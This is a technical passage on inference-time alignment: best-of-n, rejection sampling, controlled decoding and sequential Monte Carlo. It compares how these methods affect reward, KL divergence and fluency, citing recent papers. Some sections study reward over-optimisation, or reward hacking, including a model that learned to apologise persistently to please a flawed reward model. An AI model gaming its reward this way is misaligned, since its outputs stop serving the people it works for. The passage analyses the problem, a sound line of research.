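The equation also implies that a method with nearly the optimal reward must have nearly the optimal distribution, as *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) points out. If the method diverges from the base model no more than the tilted distribution does, and its average reward is lower by $\epsilon$, it is within $\lambda\epsilon$ nats of the tilted distribution. It also follows that no distribution with at least as much average reward as the tilted distribution can be closer to the base model. *Diffusion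 Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it searches for the smallest steering strength that gets an image generator to a target reward.

If positive reviews have a reward of 1 and negative ones 0, tilting with a strength of 2.2 raises the share of positive reviews from 50% to 90%, at a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the original distribution. This multiplies the probability of every positive review by 1.8 and of every negative one by 0.2. Two reviews with the same reward keep their relative odds, so a broken positive review doesn't become more likely relative to a coherent one. As the strength increases, the probability of negative reviews approaches zero and the tilted distribution approaches the one that rejection sampling produces.

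### How close best-of-n comes

Computing $Z$ would mean adding up over every possible text, so the tilted distribution is hard to use directly. Best-of-n needs only drafts and scores, and it turns out to be a tilted distribution itself, for a different reward. Its density ratio can be written as

$$n u^{n-1} = n\, e^{(n-1) \ln u}$$

which is a tilt of strength $n-1$ with $\ln u$ as the reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, likewise find that best-of-n is essentially the optimum for a transformed reward that ranks texts in the same order. According to Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, it is exactly optimal for the original reward, if no two texts tie, only when that reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of $\ln u$.

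Even when that condition fails, the loss can be very small. A common reward is the win rate, which is the average of $u$ and measures how often an output beats a fresh draft from the base model. Best-of-n wins at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, since the fresh draft is as likely as any of the other $n$ drafts to be the best. The next table compares three methods at equal KL divergence, for long texts without ties. In the table, rejection sampling accepts any draft above a fixed rank.

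| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate, tilted | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.13% | 94.12% | 92.0% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.61% | 99.61% | 99.5% |

At n = 16, best-of-n is only 0.002 nats from the tilted distribution. Rejection sampling does worse because it accepts a draft that barely passes as readily as an excellent one, though it is still optimal when the reward itself is pass or fail.

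Beirami and colleagues plotted the same trade-off for a model with just three outputs, whose probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. The curves for best-of-n and the tilted distribution were very close, with rejection sampling below both, even though the three methods could give the outputs widely different probabilities. When the strength is high, a near-optimal trade-off is therefore weaker evidence that a method's distribution is nearly identical to the tilted one, as the factor $\lambda$ in the result from Yang and colleagues implies.

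Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n and the tilted distribution converge as texts get longer, if the model draws each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and showed that the divergence per token goes to zero. But both proofs let n grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token text would need $e^{30}$ drafts, or about ten trillion. The calculation for small n is more relevant to how people use the method.

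A variant called soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution without long texts. It draws n drafts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r(y)}$, instead of always taking the highest reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the limit

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\lambda \,\|\, q_{\text{soft}}) \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{C}{n}\right)$$

where $C$ depends on the model, the reward and the strength but not on n. The density ratio is still at most n, because soft best-of-n also returns one of n drafts.

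### Why edits have no such limit

The density ratio of a text is the product of its tokens' ratios, and an edit can make each token's ratio large. Raising the logit of "19" by 6, as in the earlier example with "excellent" and "terrible", increases its probability from 0.12% to 33%, a ratio of about 270. A text with ten such tokens becomes about $10^{24}$ times as likely. Best-of-16 could make the same text at most 16 times as likely, which would still leave it too unlikely for any user to see.

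Limiting the edit at each token, as Azizi and colleagues did, slows this growth, but the allowance for the whole text still increases with length. A large density ratio isn't always harmful, since it would let an edit produce the eloquent mathematical prose that Turner and colleagues imagined. But nothing in the method distinguishes such prose from improbable gibberish like "service 19% ##".

### Common flaws and weak base models

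The limit is strong for rare failures and weak for common ones. If 10% of base outputs are clumsily written, up to 81% of best-of-16 outputs could be, since that is the chance that at least one of the 16 drafts is clumsy. The share stays at 10% if the reward is unrelated to clumsiness, falls if clumsy drafts score lower, and approaches 81% only if they consistently score higher. A larger n allows the share to rise further, which is one way that over-optimising a reward does harm.

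Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N in which the limit on the density ratio doesn't rise with the number of drafts. It draws N drafts and picks one at random from the best $N/M$, rounded up. Each draft has at most an $M/N$ chance of being picked, so the density ratio is at most $M$ however large N is. If 0.1% of drafts are incoherent, then with 1,000 drafts and $M = 16$, the variant picks from the best 63 and returns an incoherent output at most 1.6% of the time. Best-of-1,000 could return one up to 63% of the time.

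All these limits are relative to the base model, including its prompt and sampling settings. If a small model gets stuck in a loop in 30% of its long answers, selecting with a reward that doesn't measure repetition will leave that rate at about 30%. Selection can lower the rate only if the reward penalises loops and at least one of the drafts avoids them.

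## What does resampling cost, and when does it fail?

The limit that keeps broken text rare in resampled outputs also applies to rare text that someone wants, so if the base model almost never shows a behaviour, resampling needs an enormous number of drafts to find it. Resampling can also make answers worse when the reward is a poor measure of quality, though it usually doesn't damage fluency the way a strong edit does.

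### The price of a rare behaviour

If a share $a$ of base outputs shows the behaviour, rejection sampling needs $1/a$ drafts on average. It needs about $3/a$ drafts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The table shows how much sampling this takes for 300-token reviews.

| Share of base outputs | Average drafts | Drafts for a 95% chance | Average tokens generated | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
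| 1 in 2 | 2 | 5 | 600 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 59 | 6,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 300,000 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 300 million | 13.8 |

Reaching a divergence of $k$ nats therefore takes $e^k$ drafts on average. Best-of-n takes more, about $e^{k+1}$ for long texts when $k$ is above roughly 2.

In general, a better way of choosing among drafts can't avoid the need for many drafts. Sriraman and Block consider targets that make some texts $M$ times as likely as the base model does. They prove that, for some such targets, any method that only draws and scores base outputs needs about $M$ drafts to come close to the target's win rate, even with a perfect reward.

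For rewards that vary by degree, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a similar limit. Suppose the rewards of base outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any distribution $K$ nats from the base, and any positive number $t$,

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimizes the right side, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Raising the average reward by 2, 3 or 5 standard deviations therefore requires $K$ to be at least 2, 4.5 or 12.5 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 7, 90 and 268,000 drafts respectively.

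### Long texts

Best-of-n can need many more drafts to find a large gain when the text is longer. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) analyse texts with $m$ independent parts. Each part has a reward between 0 and 1, and the text's reward is their average. An average over many parts is rarely far from its mean. The chance that a draft beats the mean by $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$, so best-of-n needs at least roughly $e^{2m\epsilon^2}$ drafts to find one that does.

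Suppose half the sentences in a model's reviews are positive and someone wants 70%. Resampling whole reviews takes at least about 5 drafts for a review of 20 sentences, 3,000 for 100 sentences, and 26 billion for 300. If they could choose each sentence separately, two drafts per sentence would raise the share to 75% at any length.

Verdun and colleagues stress that real text doesn't fit this model, since tokens depend on earlier ones and rewards are rarely a simple sum. An enthusiastic review tends to be enthusiastic throughout, so real drafts probably differ from each other more than in the model, and best-of-n should do better than these numbers. The result is still a reason to choose among shorter pieces of text instead of whole drafts. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many drafts.

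### Soft best-of-n

The only setting in best-of-n is the number of drafts. Soft best-of-n adds a second setting, the strength $\lambda$, and picks one of the n drafts with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r(y)}$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the method returns a random draft, and when $\lambda$ is very high, it becomes ordinary best-of-n.

In the restaurant example, a tilt of strength 2.2 raises the share of positive reviews from 50% to 90%. Soft best-of-n at the same strength gives 83% with 4 drafts and 89% with 16. It falls short of 90% partly because sometimes every draft is negative.

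For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that soft best-of-n stays within $\epsilon$ nats of the tilted distribution if

$$\lambda \le \ln(1 + 4n\epsilon)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, 16 drafts allow a strength of 2.0, and 1,000 drafts allow 6.0. Beyond small values of strength, the number of drafts needed still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit.

### When more drafts make the answer worse

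So far we have assumed that the reward is correct. In practice it often comes from a model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and such a model makes mistakes. The more drafts we sample, the more likely one of them gets a high score by mistake. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation or reward hacking.

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, selected answers with the smaller models, and scored the selected answers with the large one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain from best-of-n followed

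$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 drafts. At 60,000 drafts, two thirds of the peak gain would remain. Best-of-n over-optimises slowly because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both made the decline milder.

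Part of the winning answer's score is luck. If the reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, only half of the gain in reward is a gain in quality. This noise makes best-of-n less effective but never makes the true gain fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score longer answers higher even where the extra length no longer helps. The team had seen optimised models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

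*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. A language model trained on that reward apologised persistently, and then its training collapsed. Best-of-n with the same reward would presumably favour apologetic drafts too, but the base model would still have written them.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the stand-in experiment with newer models, up to 8,192 drafts and 600 to 300,000 training comparisons. The best true reward they reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth is slow under either. In their theory, the useful divergence also grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This suggests that the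 number of drafts can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons before over-optimisation becomes a serious risk.

### Coverage and the accuracy of the reward

Rare behaviours also require a more accurate reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well a base distribution $p$ covers a target $q$ by the average density ratio over the target's outputs:

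$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

A larger $C$ means worse coverage. If the target is the set of outputs that pass a test, every ratio is $1/a$, so $C$ is the average number of drafts rejection sampling needs.

Regret is how far a method's average true reward falls short of the target's. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model's root-mean-square error on base outputs is $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constant factors, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-n by

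$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

As n grows, the first term falls because more drafts make a good one more likely, and the second rises because selection turns up more of the reward model's mistakes. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is 0.56 at n = 100, 0.31 at n = 440 and 0.91 at n = 8,192.

They also prove that no method that only draws and scores base outputs can guarantee a regret below $\frac{1}{4}\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. With the same error of 0.01, this lower bound is 0.025 for a behaviour that appears once in 100 outputs and 0.25 for one that appears once in 10,000. So a reward that is accurate enough to choose among common behaviours may be useless for finding a rare one, even with unlimited compute.

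### Remedies

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which gives zero weight to outputs whose reward is below a threshold and increases the weight linearly with reward above it. The largest density ratio is proportional to the strength, whereas in the tilted distribution it can grow exponentially. Drawing more drafts can't reduce the method's expected performance below a guaranteed level.

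They tested it with 8,192 drafts from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on school mathematics. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draft, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method raised it by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they tuned its strength but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

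Sriraman and Block argue that best-of-n doesn't need replacing. With a well-chosen n, it comes close to the best win rate any such method can achieve, though the same isn't claimed for average reward. Too large an n still does harm, and to prevent this they suggest the variant that picks at random from a top-scoring share of the drafts. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as drafts are added, but they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice.

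Another approach is to penalize unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they subtract that error from the reward. The table shows accuracy for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

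| Test | Reward alone (%) | Reward minus penalty (%) | Penalty alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, picking the most typical answer, regardless of reward, worked best, so this reward model was evidently unreliable there. It is also the weakest reward model that Huang and colleagues tested.

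Such failures seem to be uncommon when n is moderate. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n can get worse with more answers only if true quality falls somewhere as the reward rises, and that only the top-scoring answers matter when n is large. At n = 64, half of all selected answers come from roughly the top 1% by reward. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code.

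Three of those six reward models lowered the share of correct programs as soon as there was more than one draft to choose from, and by n = 32 the share had fallen by 8 to 17 percentage points. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a maximum n and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, this cap raised correctness by an average of 9 points compared with always using 32 drafts. The method needs answers already marked right or wrong, and it can't rule out a decline beyond 32 drafts.

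### Poor answers and broken text

A bad reward may select a draft that is too long, too apologetic or incorrect, but unlike a damaging edit, it doesn't change the model's computation. The selected draft will usually be fluent because most of the base model's drafts are. The drops in accuracy above are therefore not evidence of lost fluency, which none of these studies measured.

Resampling can still select disfluent text if the base model sometimes writes it, the reward scores it above the other drafts, and n is large enough for such a draft to appear. For example, a reward that only counted words of praise would give a high score to a draft stuck repeating "wonderful". A trained reward model might make the same mistake, since its training data probably contained few loops.

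This failure is fairly easy to prevent because the drafts are complete before anyone chooses, so a simple check can discard loops first. If only one draft in 10,000 is a loop, this wastes very little computation. A user could also discard the broken outputs of an edited model, but if the edit breaks nine texts out of ten, each usable text takes ten runs on average.

### Less variety between answers

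Selection also makes the answers from repeated runs more alike. In the two-output example from Beirami and colleagues, best-of-10 returns the better output 99.9% of the time. Long texts still rarely repeat word for word. For example, if no review has a probability above one in a million under the base model, two runs of best-of-16 return the same review at most 0.0016% of the time.

Resampled outputs can still become alike in content. Suppose 60% of a model's positive reviews mainly praise the food, 30% the service and 10% the decor, and the reward is always highest for food and lowest for decor. Picking the highest-reward review from four drafts changes the shares to 97.4%, 2.6% and 0.01%. A pass-or-fail test that accepts all three kinds would keep the original proportions. Soft best-of-n at a low strength would keep more of the variety than ordinary best-of-n, but the reward would be lower.

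This matters little to someone who asks for one review, but more to someone who wants twenty different ones. It would be easy to miss in a study that scores each answer separately.

### Compute and delay

Best-of-n has to generate n complete answers and score each one. The penalty Yu and colleagues use adds two more neural network passes per answer, which together take about as much compute as scoring it again.

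Resampling can increase the delay much less than it increases the compute, because the drafts can run in parallel. With enough hardware, the user waits only for the longest draft and then for the scoring. If 5% of drafts have 1,000 tokens and the rest have 300, a best-of-16 user waits for a long draft 56% of the time. The delay is less predictable when rejection sampling generates one draft at a time. If the desired behaviour appears in one draft in 20, about one user in twenty waits for more than 58 drafts. With either method, the user can't start reading until a draft has been chosen, whereas an edited model can show each word as it writes it.

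### What edits can reach

Editing takes one run per output, however rare the behaviour is in the base model. Suppose each sentence in a 20-sentence review has a 10% chance of mentioning the wine, independently of the others. The base model would mention it in all 20 sentences of about one review in $10^{20}$. An edit that raised the chance to 90% per sentence would do so in about one review in eight.

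Under the limit from Aouad and colleagues for graded rewards, best-of-256 can raise the average reward by at most 3.0 standard deviations, because its divergence is at most 4.55 nats. The limit for an edit with a divergence of 30 nats is 7.7 standard deviations. The edit may fall far short of that because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a change can add divergence without improving the reward at all, and broken text is an extreme case of this.

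In the carrot experiments by Macocco and colleagues, an edit could introduce carrots in a single run, though in the base models it often made the text loop as well. An unedited model asked to "Tell a story" presumably writes about carrots very rarely, so resampling would need a great many drafts.

A prompt often reduces the number of samples needed to get a rare behaviour, because it changes the base distribution that resampling draws from. If asking for a story about carrots raises the share of drafts that mention them from one in 10,000 to one in two, rejection sampling needs two drafts on average. Editing activations is most justified when no prompt makes the behaviour common enough to sample, as with the eloquent mathematical prose that Turner and colleagues imagined.

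## Does controlled decoding, which works token by token, preserve fluency too?

Controlled decoding usually keeps text fluent if the control is moderate and the predictions guiding it are good. Its guarantee of fluency is weaker than that of choosing among whole outputs, because it can introduce an error at every token. Choosing between blocks of tokens, or developing several partial texts in parallel, restores some of the protection.

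### Turning a target for whole texts into a rule for tokens

The predictions of the final reward come from a value function, which scores the unfinished text. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, start from the ideal case, where the predictions are perfect and the goal is the tilted distribution. Let

$$F(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{\lambda r(y)} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

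be the average of the tilting factor $e^{\lambda r(y)}$ over all the ways the unmodified model might finish the text. If we add up over those endings, the tilted distribution gives the unfinished text a probability of $p(y_{\le t})F(y_{\le t})/Z$. Dividing by the same expression one token earlier gives the rule for the next token:

$$p_\lambda(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{F(y_{\le t})}{F(y_{<t})}$$

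Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use a simpler factor, the exponential of the expected reward:

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_p[r(y) \mid y_{\le t}]}$$

The exact rule averages the exponential, while this one takes the exponential of the average. Suppose a model has written "The food was", a positive review has a reward of 1, a negative review has a reward of 0, and the strength is 2.2, as in the earlier example.

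| Next token | Base probability | Chance of a positive review | Exact rule | Expected-reward rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 30% | 95% | 52% | 61% |
| fine | 40% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| terrible | 30% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

"Fine" does worse under the expected-reward rule than under the exact rule. The expected-reward rule assumes that the unmodified model will write the rest of the review and turn negative half the time, while the exact rule accounts for the steering of later tokens. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, if the unmodified model finishes the text, the expected-reward rule gives the best trade-off at each token between expected reward and that token's KL divergence. The two rules agree if every token contributes to the reward independently of the others.

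The two rules differ most at high strengths. As the strength $\lambda$ grows, the exact rule approaches rejection sampling, and in this example "fine" keeps its 40% probability. The expected-reward rule approaches always picking the token with the highest predicted reward, even if that token is very unlikely under the base model. At a strength of 20, it picks "excellent" more than 99.9% of the time.

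### What the base probabilities protect

Both rules multiply the base model's own probability by a factor, so an unlikely token stays unlikely unless its factor is much larger than the other tokens' factors. If predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, no factor can be more than $e^\lambda$ times another, which is about 9 at a strength of $\lambda = 2.2$. In the earlier example, "19" had a probability of 0.12%. Controlled decoding could raise that to 1.1% at most, and only if the predicted reward was 1 for "19" and 0 for every alternative. The activation edit that added 6 to the logit of "19" raised its probability to 33%.

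The model also computes its probabilities from unedited activations at every step. If decoding produces an odd word, the model processes it like any other odd word and can often continue sensibly.

With perfect predictions, the exact rule has an even stronger guarantee. The density ratio of a whole text is the product of its tokens' factors, and in that product every intermediate $F$ cancels:

$$\prod_t \frac{F(y_{\le t})}{F(y_{<t})} = \frac{e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}$$

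At a strength of 2.2, no review becomes more than 1.8 times as likely, whether it has 30 tokens or 3,000. Exact token-by-token control is therefore as safe for fluency as choosing among whole outputs, because both limit how much more likely any output can become.

The cancellation fails when the predictions are imperfect, and it generally fails for the expected-reward rule even when they are perfect. Then only the limit on each token remains, and these limits multiply over the text. If ten tokens each become 9 times as likely, the text becomes about 3.5 billion times as likely. That is far below the $10^{24}$ in the earlier example of an edit, but far above the limit of 16 for best-of-16.

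### Small errors at every token

Computing $F$ exactly would require summing over every possible ending, so people usually train a network to estimate it. A common method, FUDGE, samples complete texts from the base model, cuts each one off at every position, and trains the network to predict the complete text's reward from each fragment.

Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors in these estimates accumulate. Suppose a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a test rejects any text containing *c*. The correct distribution then has *a* and *b* each 50% of the time. If the value function overrates every text ending in *a* by 10% and is otherwise exact, the controlled model picks *a* 52.4% of the time.

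The resulting distribution is close to the correct one for a single token, but the difference grows with length. Total variation measures this difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. Here it is about 0.02 for one token, 0.32 for 300 tokens and 0.81 for 3,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to the square root of the length, until it is close to its maximum of 1.

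Text can still be good when the total variation is large. The 300-letter text contains about 157 a's instead of 150, and its KL divergence from the correct distribution is only 0.34 nats. Readers of a restaurant review would hardly notice a word that appeared 5% too often. The danger is greater if earlier errors lead to more errors, for example if the value function overrates each further "wonderful" because the review already contains several.

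The errors don't accumulate if the estimates are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some other reward. The intermediate factors then cancel again, and the method samples correctly from a slightly wrong target. But there is no particular reason to expect consistent estimates from a network trained directly on fragments.

Some errors weaken the control without making the text less fluent. For example, if the value function lags by one token, it gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so the output is the same as the base model's.

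Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is to let the method either append a token or remove the last one at each step, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values. If the value function overestimated a token, the options after it have low estimated values by comparison, so the method is more likely to remove that token. With an accurate reward for finished texts, this removes the bias even if the intermediate estimates are imperfect. However, the method takes longer, because the number of steps in their guarantee grows with at least the square of the text's length.

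### Short-sighted filtering

Many systems skip the value function and just block tokens that break a rule. This can distort the text badly, even though the model still chooses among the remaining tokens in its usual proportions.

Suppose a model opens its reviews with "Sadly" or "Happily" equally often, and we want only reviews without criticism. Only 1% of the reviews that begin with "Sadly" are acceptable, while all of those that begin with "Happily" are. A filter that blocks critical words as they come up allows both openings, so half of the reviews still begin with "Sadly". The filter then forces each of these into one of the few acceptable endings, as in "Sadly, the food was excellent".

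Discarding unacceptable reviews after they are finished gives a very different result. Out of 200 drafts, 100 begin with "Happily", and all of these are acceptable. The other 100 begin with "Sadly", and only one of these is acceptable. So about 1% of the accepted reviews begin with "Sadly".

The density ratios show the harm to fluency. Rejection sampling makes every acceptable review about twice as likely as before. Filtering makes the acceptable "Sadly" reviews 100 times as likely on average, because they make up half the output but only 0.5% of what the base model writes. In general, if the filter leaves a share $m_t$ of the probability at step $t$, the density ratio of a finished text is

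$$\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \prod_t \frac{1}{m_t}$$

The ratio is largest for texts that the filter interfered with most. Filtering does no harm if every permitted token is equally likely to lead to an acceptable ending, because the correct factor is then the same for every permitted token.

The best-studied case is grammar-constrained decoding, which makes a model produce valid computer code or database queries by masking every token that would break the syntax. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to write one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls the missing factor, the probability that the model would finish validly, "expected future grammaticality".

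*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five digits, each 0 or 1. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. A model that assigns all strings equal probability should produce each valid one 1/17 of the time. With masking, it starts with 0 half the time and then has only one way to continue, so it writes 00000 half the time.

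In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model tested on 14 grammars for logical expressions, the KL divergence of masking from correct conditioning ranged from 0.006 to 0.52 nats and averaged 0.16. A small classifier was then trained to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the parser's current state and the candidate token. Multiplying each token's probability by this estimate cut the average to 0.04 nats and reduced the divergence on 12 of the 14 grammars, while taking no more time than masking alone. On four database queries, this correction helped with three and made the fourth worse.

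These divergences probably understate the problem. Özgü and colleagues compared probabilities only across valid strings the unmodified model had produced in 1,000 attempts. The strangest outputs of masking are strings the model would almost never write by itself, so most of them would be missing from the comparison.

To test ordinary prose, Rohatgi and colleagues had a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32-token sentences without the letter "e", using either masking or their own method, which can delete tokens it has already written. A model judge rated the sentences written with deletions more coherent, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probabilities. Neither method used a trained value function, so the difference came from being able to delete a bad start.

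### Developing several texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects short-sighted choices without deleting anything. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it as a way to sample from a model's distribution under a constraint. One version works as follows:

1. Start several partial texts, and extend each by one permitted token.
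2. Multiply each text's weight by $m_t$, the share of probability that the filter left at that step.
3. When the weights become very uneven, draw a new set of partial texts from the current ones in proportion to weight. This copies promising texts and drops poor ones.
4. Repeat until the texts are finished, then pick one in proportion to weight.

With 16 partial reviews, about eight start with "Sadly" and eight with "Happily". The filter repeatedly lowers the weights of the "Sadly" reviews until they average 0.01, while the "Happily" reviews keep a weight of 1. The "Sadly" reviews then hold $0.08/8.08$, or about 1%, of the total weight, which is the correct share. The result is approximate with only a few reviews and approaches the correct distribution as their number grows.

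If the weights change only after a text breaks a rule, the method may drop good texts too early or keep bad ones too long. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) therefore adds learned functions that predict the final target from a partial text, much like value functions. Errors in these functions matter less than in ordinary controlled decoding, because the final weights can correct for them if enough texts survive. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo with a reward and does not need to train such functions.

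### Choosing blocks instead of tokens

Mudgal and colleagues also tried blockwise best-of-K, a compromise between controlling each token and choosing among whole outputs. It draws K continuations of, say, 16 tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats from there. This avoids the exponential number of drafts that whole-output selection can need for long texts.

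"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" plots reward against KL divergence for a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the reward was the length of the answer, tokenwise control beat several methods that retrain the model, but blockwise selection and best-of-K did better. Blockwise selection with K = 6 gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise control improved little on the retrained models, while blockwise selection improved on them substantially but didn't match best-of-K.

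The quality of the predictions probably explains much of this. Mudgal and colleagues measured how often each scorer gave the higher score to whichever of two finished answers people preferred. The reward model did so 71% of the time and the value functions only 63%. Best-of-K uses the reward model directly, blockwise selection uses a less accurate value function once per block, and tokenwise control uses it at every token. In the same experiment, shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off.

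For a text of $L$ tokens in blocks of $M$, the KL divergence is at most

$$\left(\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right) \left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil$$

This is the limit for best-of-K multiplied by the number of blocks. With K = 4 and 16-token blocks, a 300-token review has 19 blocks and a limit of 12.1 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing among four whole reviews. (Mudgal and colleagues' curves for blockwise selection and best-of-K use these upper limits, not exact divergences.)

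A higher limit doesn't make every kind of fault more likely. Each block is chosen from four that the base model wrote to continue the text so far, so choosing makes a broken block at most four times as likely. If the base model never has more than a 0.1% chance of writing a broken block, at most 7.6% of the selected reviews contain one, which is about the same limit as for best-of-4.

Blockwise selection gives much less protection against faults spread over many blocks. Suppose half of all blocks contain a word of praise, independently of each other, and the value function always prefers those that do. The base model praises something in all 19 blocks of about one review in 500,000. Blockwise selection with K = 4 does so in 29% of reviews, while choosing among four whole reviews could do so in at most one in 130,000. Each block might read well, but the review as a whole could be tiresome.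 Selecting at every block also lets the method produce behaviour that is too rare for whole-output selection to find.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applied blockwise selection to several rewards at once. Its method, RMOD, reweights the rewards at every block, giving the most weight to the worst-performing one. It was tested on helpfulness and harmlessness with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and answers of up to 256 tokens, so a 256-token block is a whole answer.

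| Block length (tokens) | Candidates per block | Worst-case reward | KL divergence at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.95 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.27 | 27.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.80 | 3.0 |

Choosing among short blocks takes less computation than choosing among whole answers, but whole answers give more reward for the same limit on divergence. Sampling four candidates per 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward than sampling 16 whole answers, with a quarter as many generated tokens, but the limit on divergence was three times as high. At a limit of about 3 nats, choosing among whole answers gave more reward (0.80 against 0.68), though it needed eight times as many candidates.

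The advantage in reward also shrank under a separate judge. GPT-4o compared each method's answers with the unmodified model's on both criteria, and counted a win only if the worse of the two scores had improved. RMOD with 16 candidates won 59.1% of the time, compared with 58.5% for best-of-16 when it used the reward model directly to select for helpfulness alone.

### Measured fluency

KL divergence measures fluency only indirectly, and neither Mudgal and colleagues nor Son and colleagues measured fluency separately. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its task, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to continue a conversation while using up to six grammatical constructions that a language learner should practise, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing".

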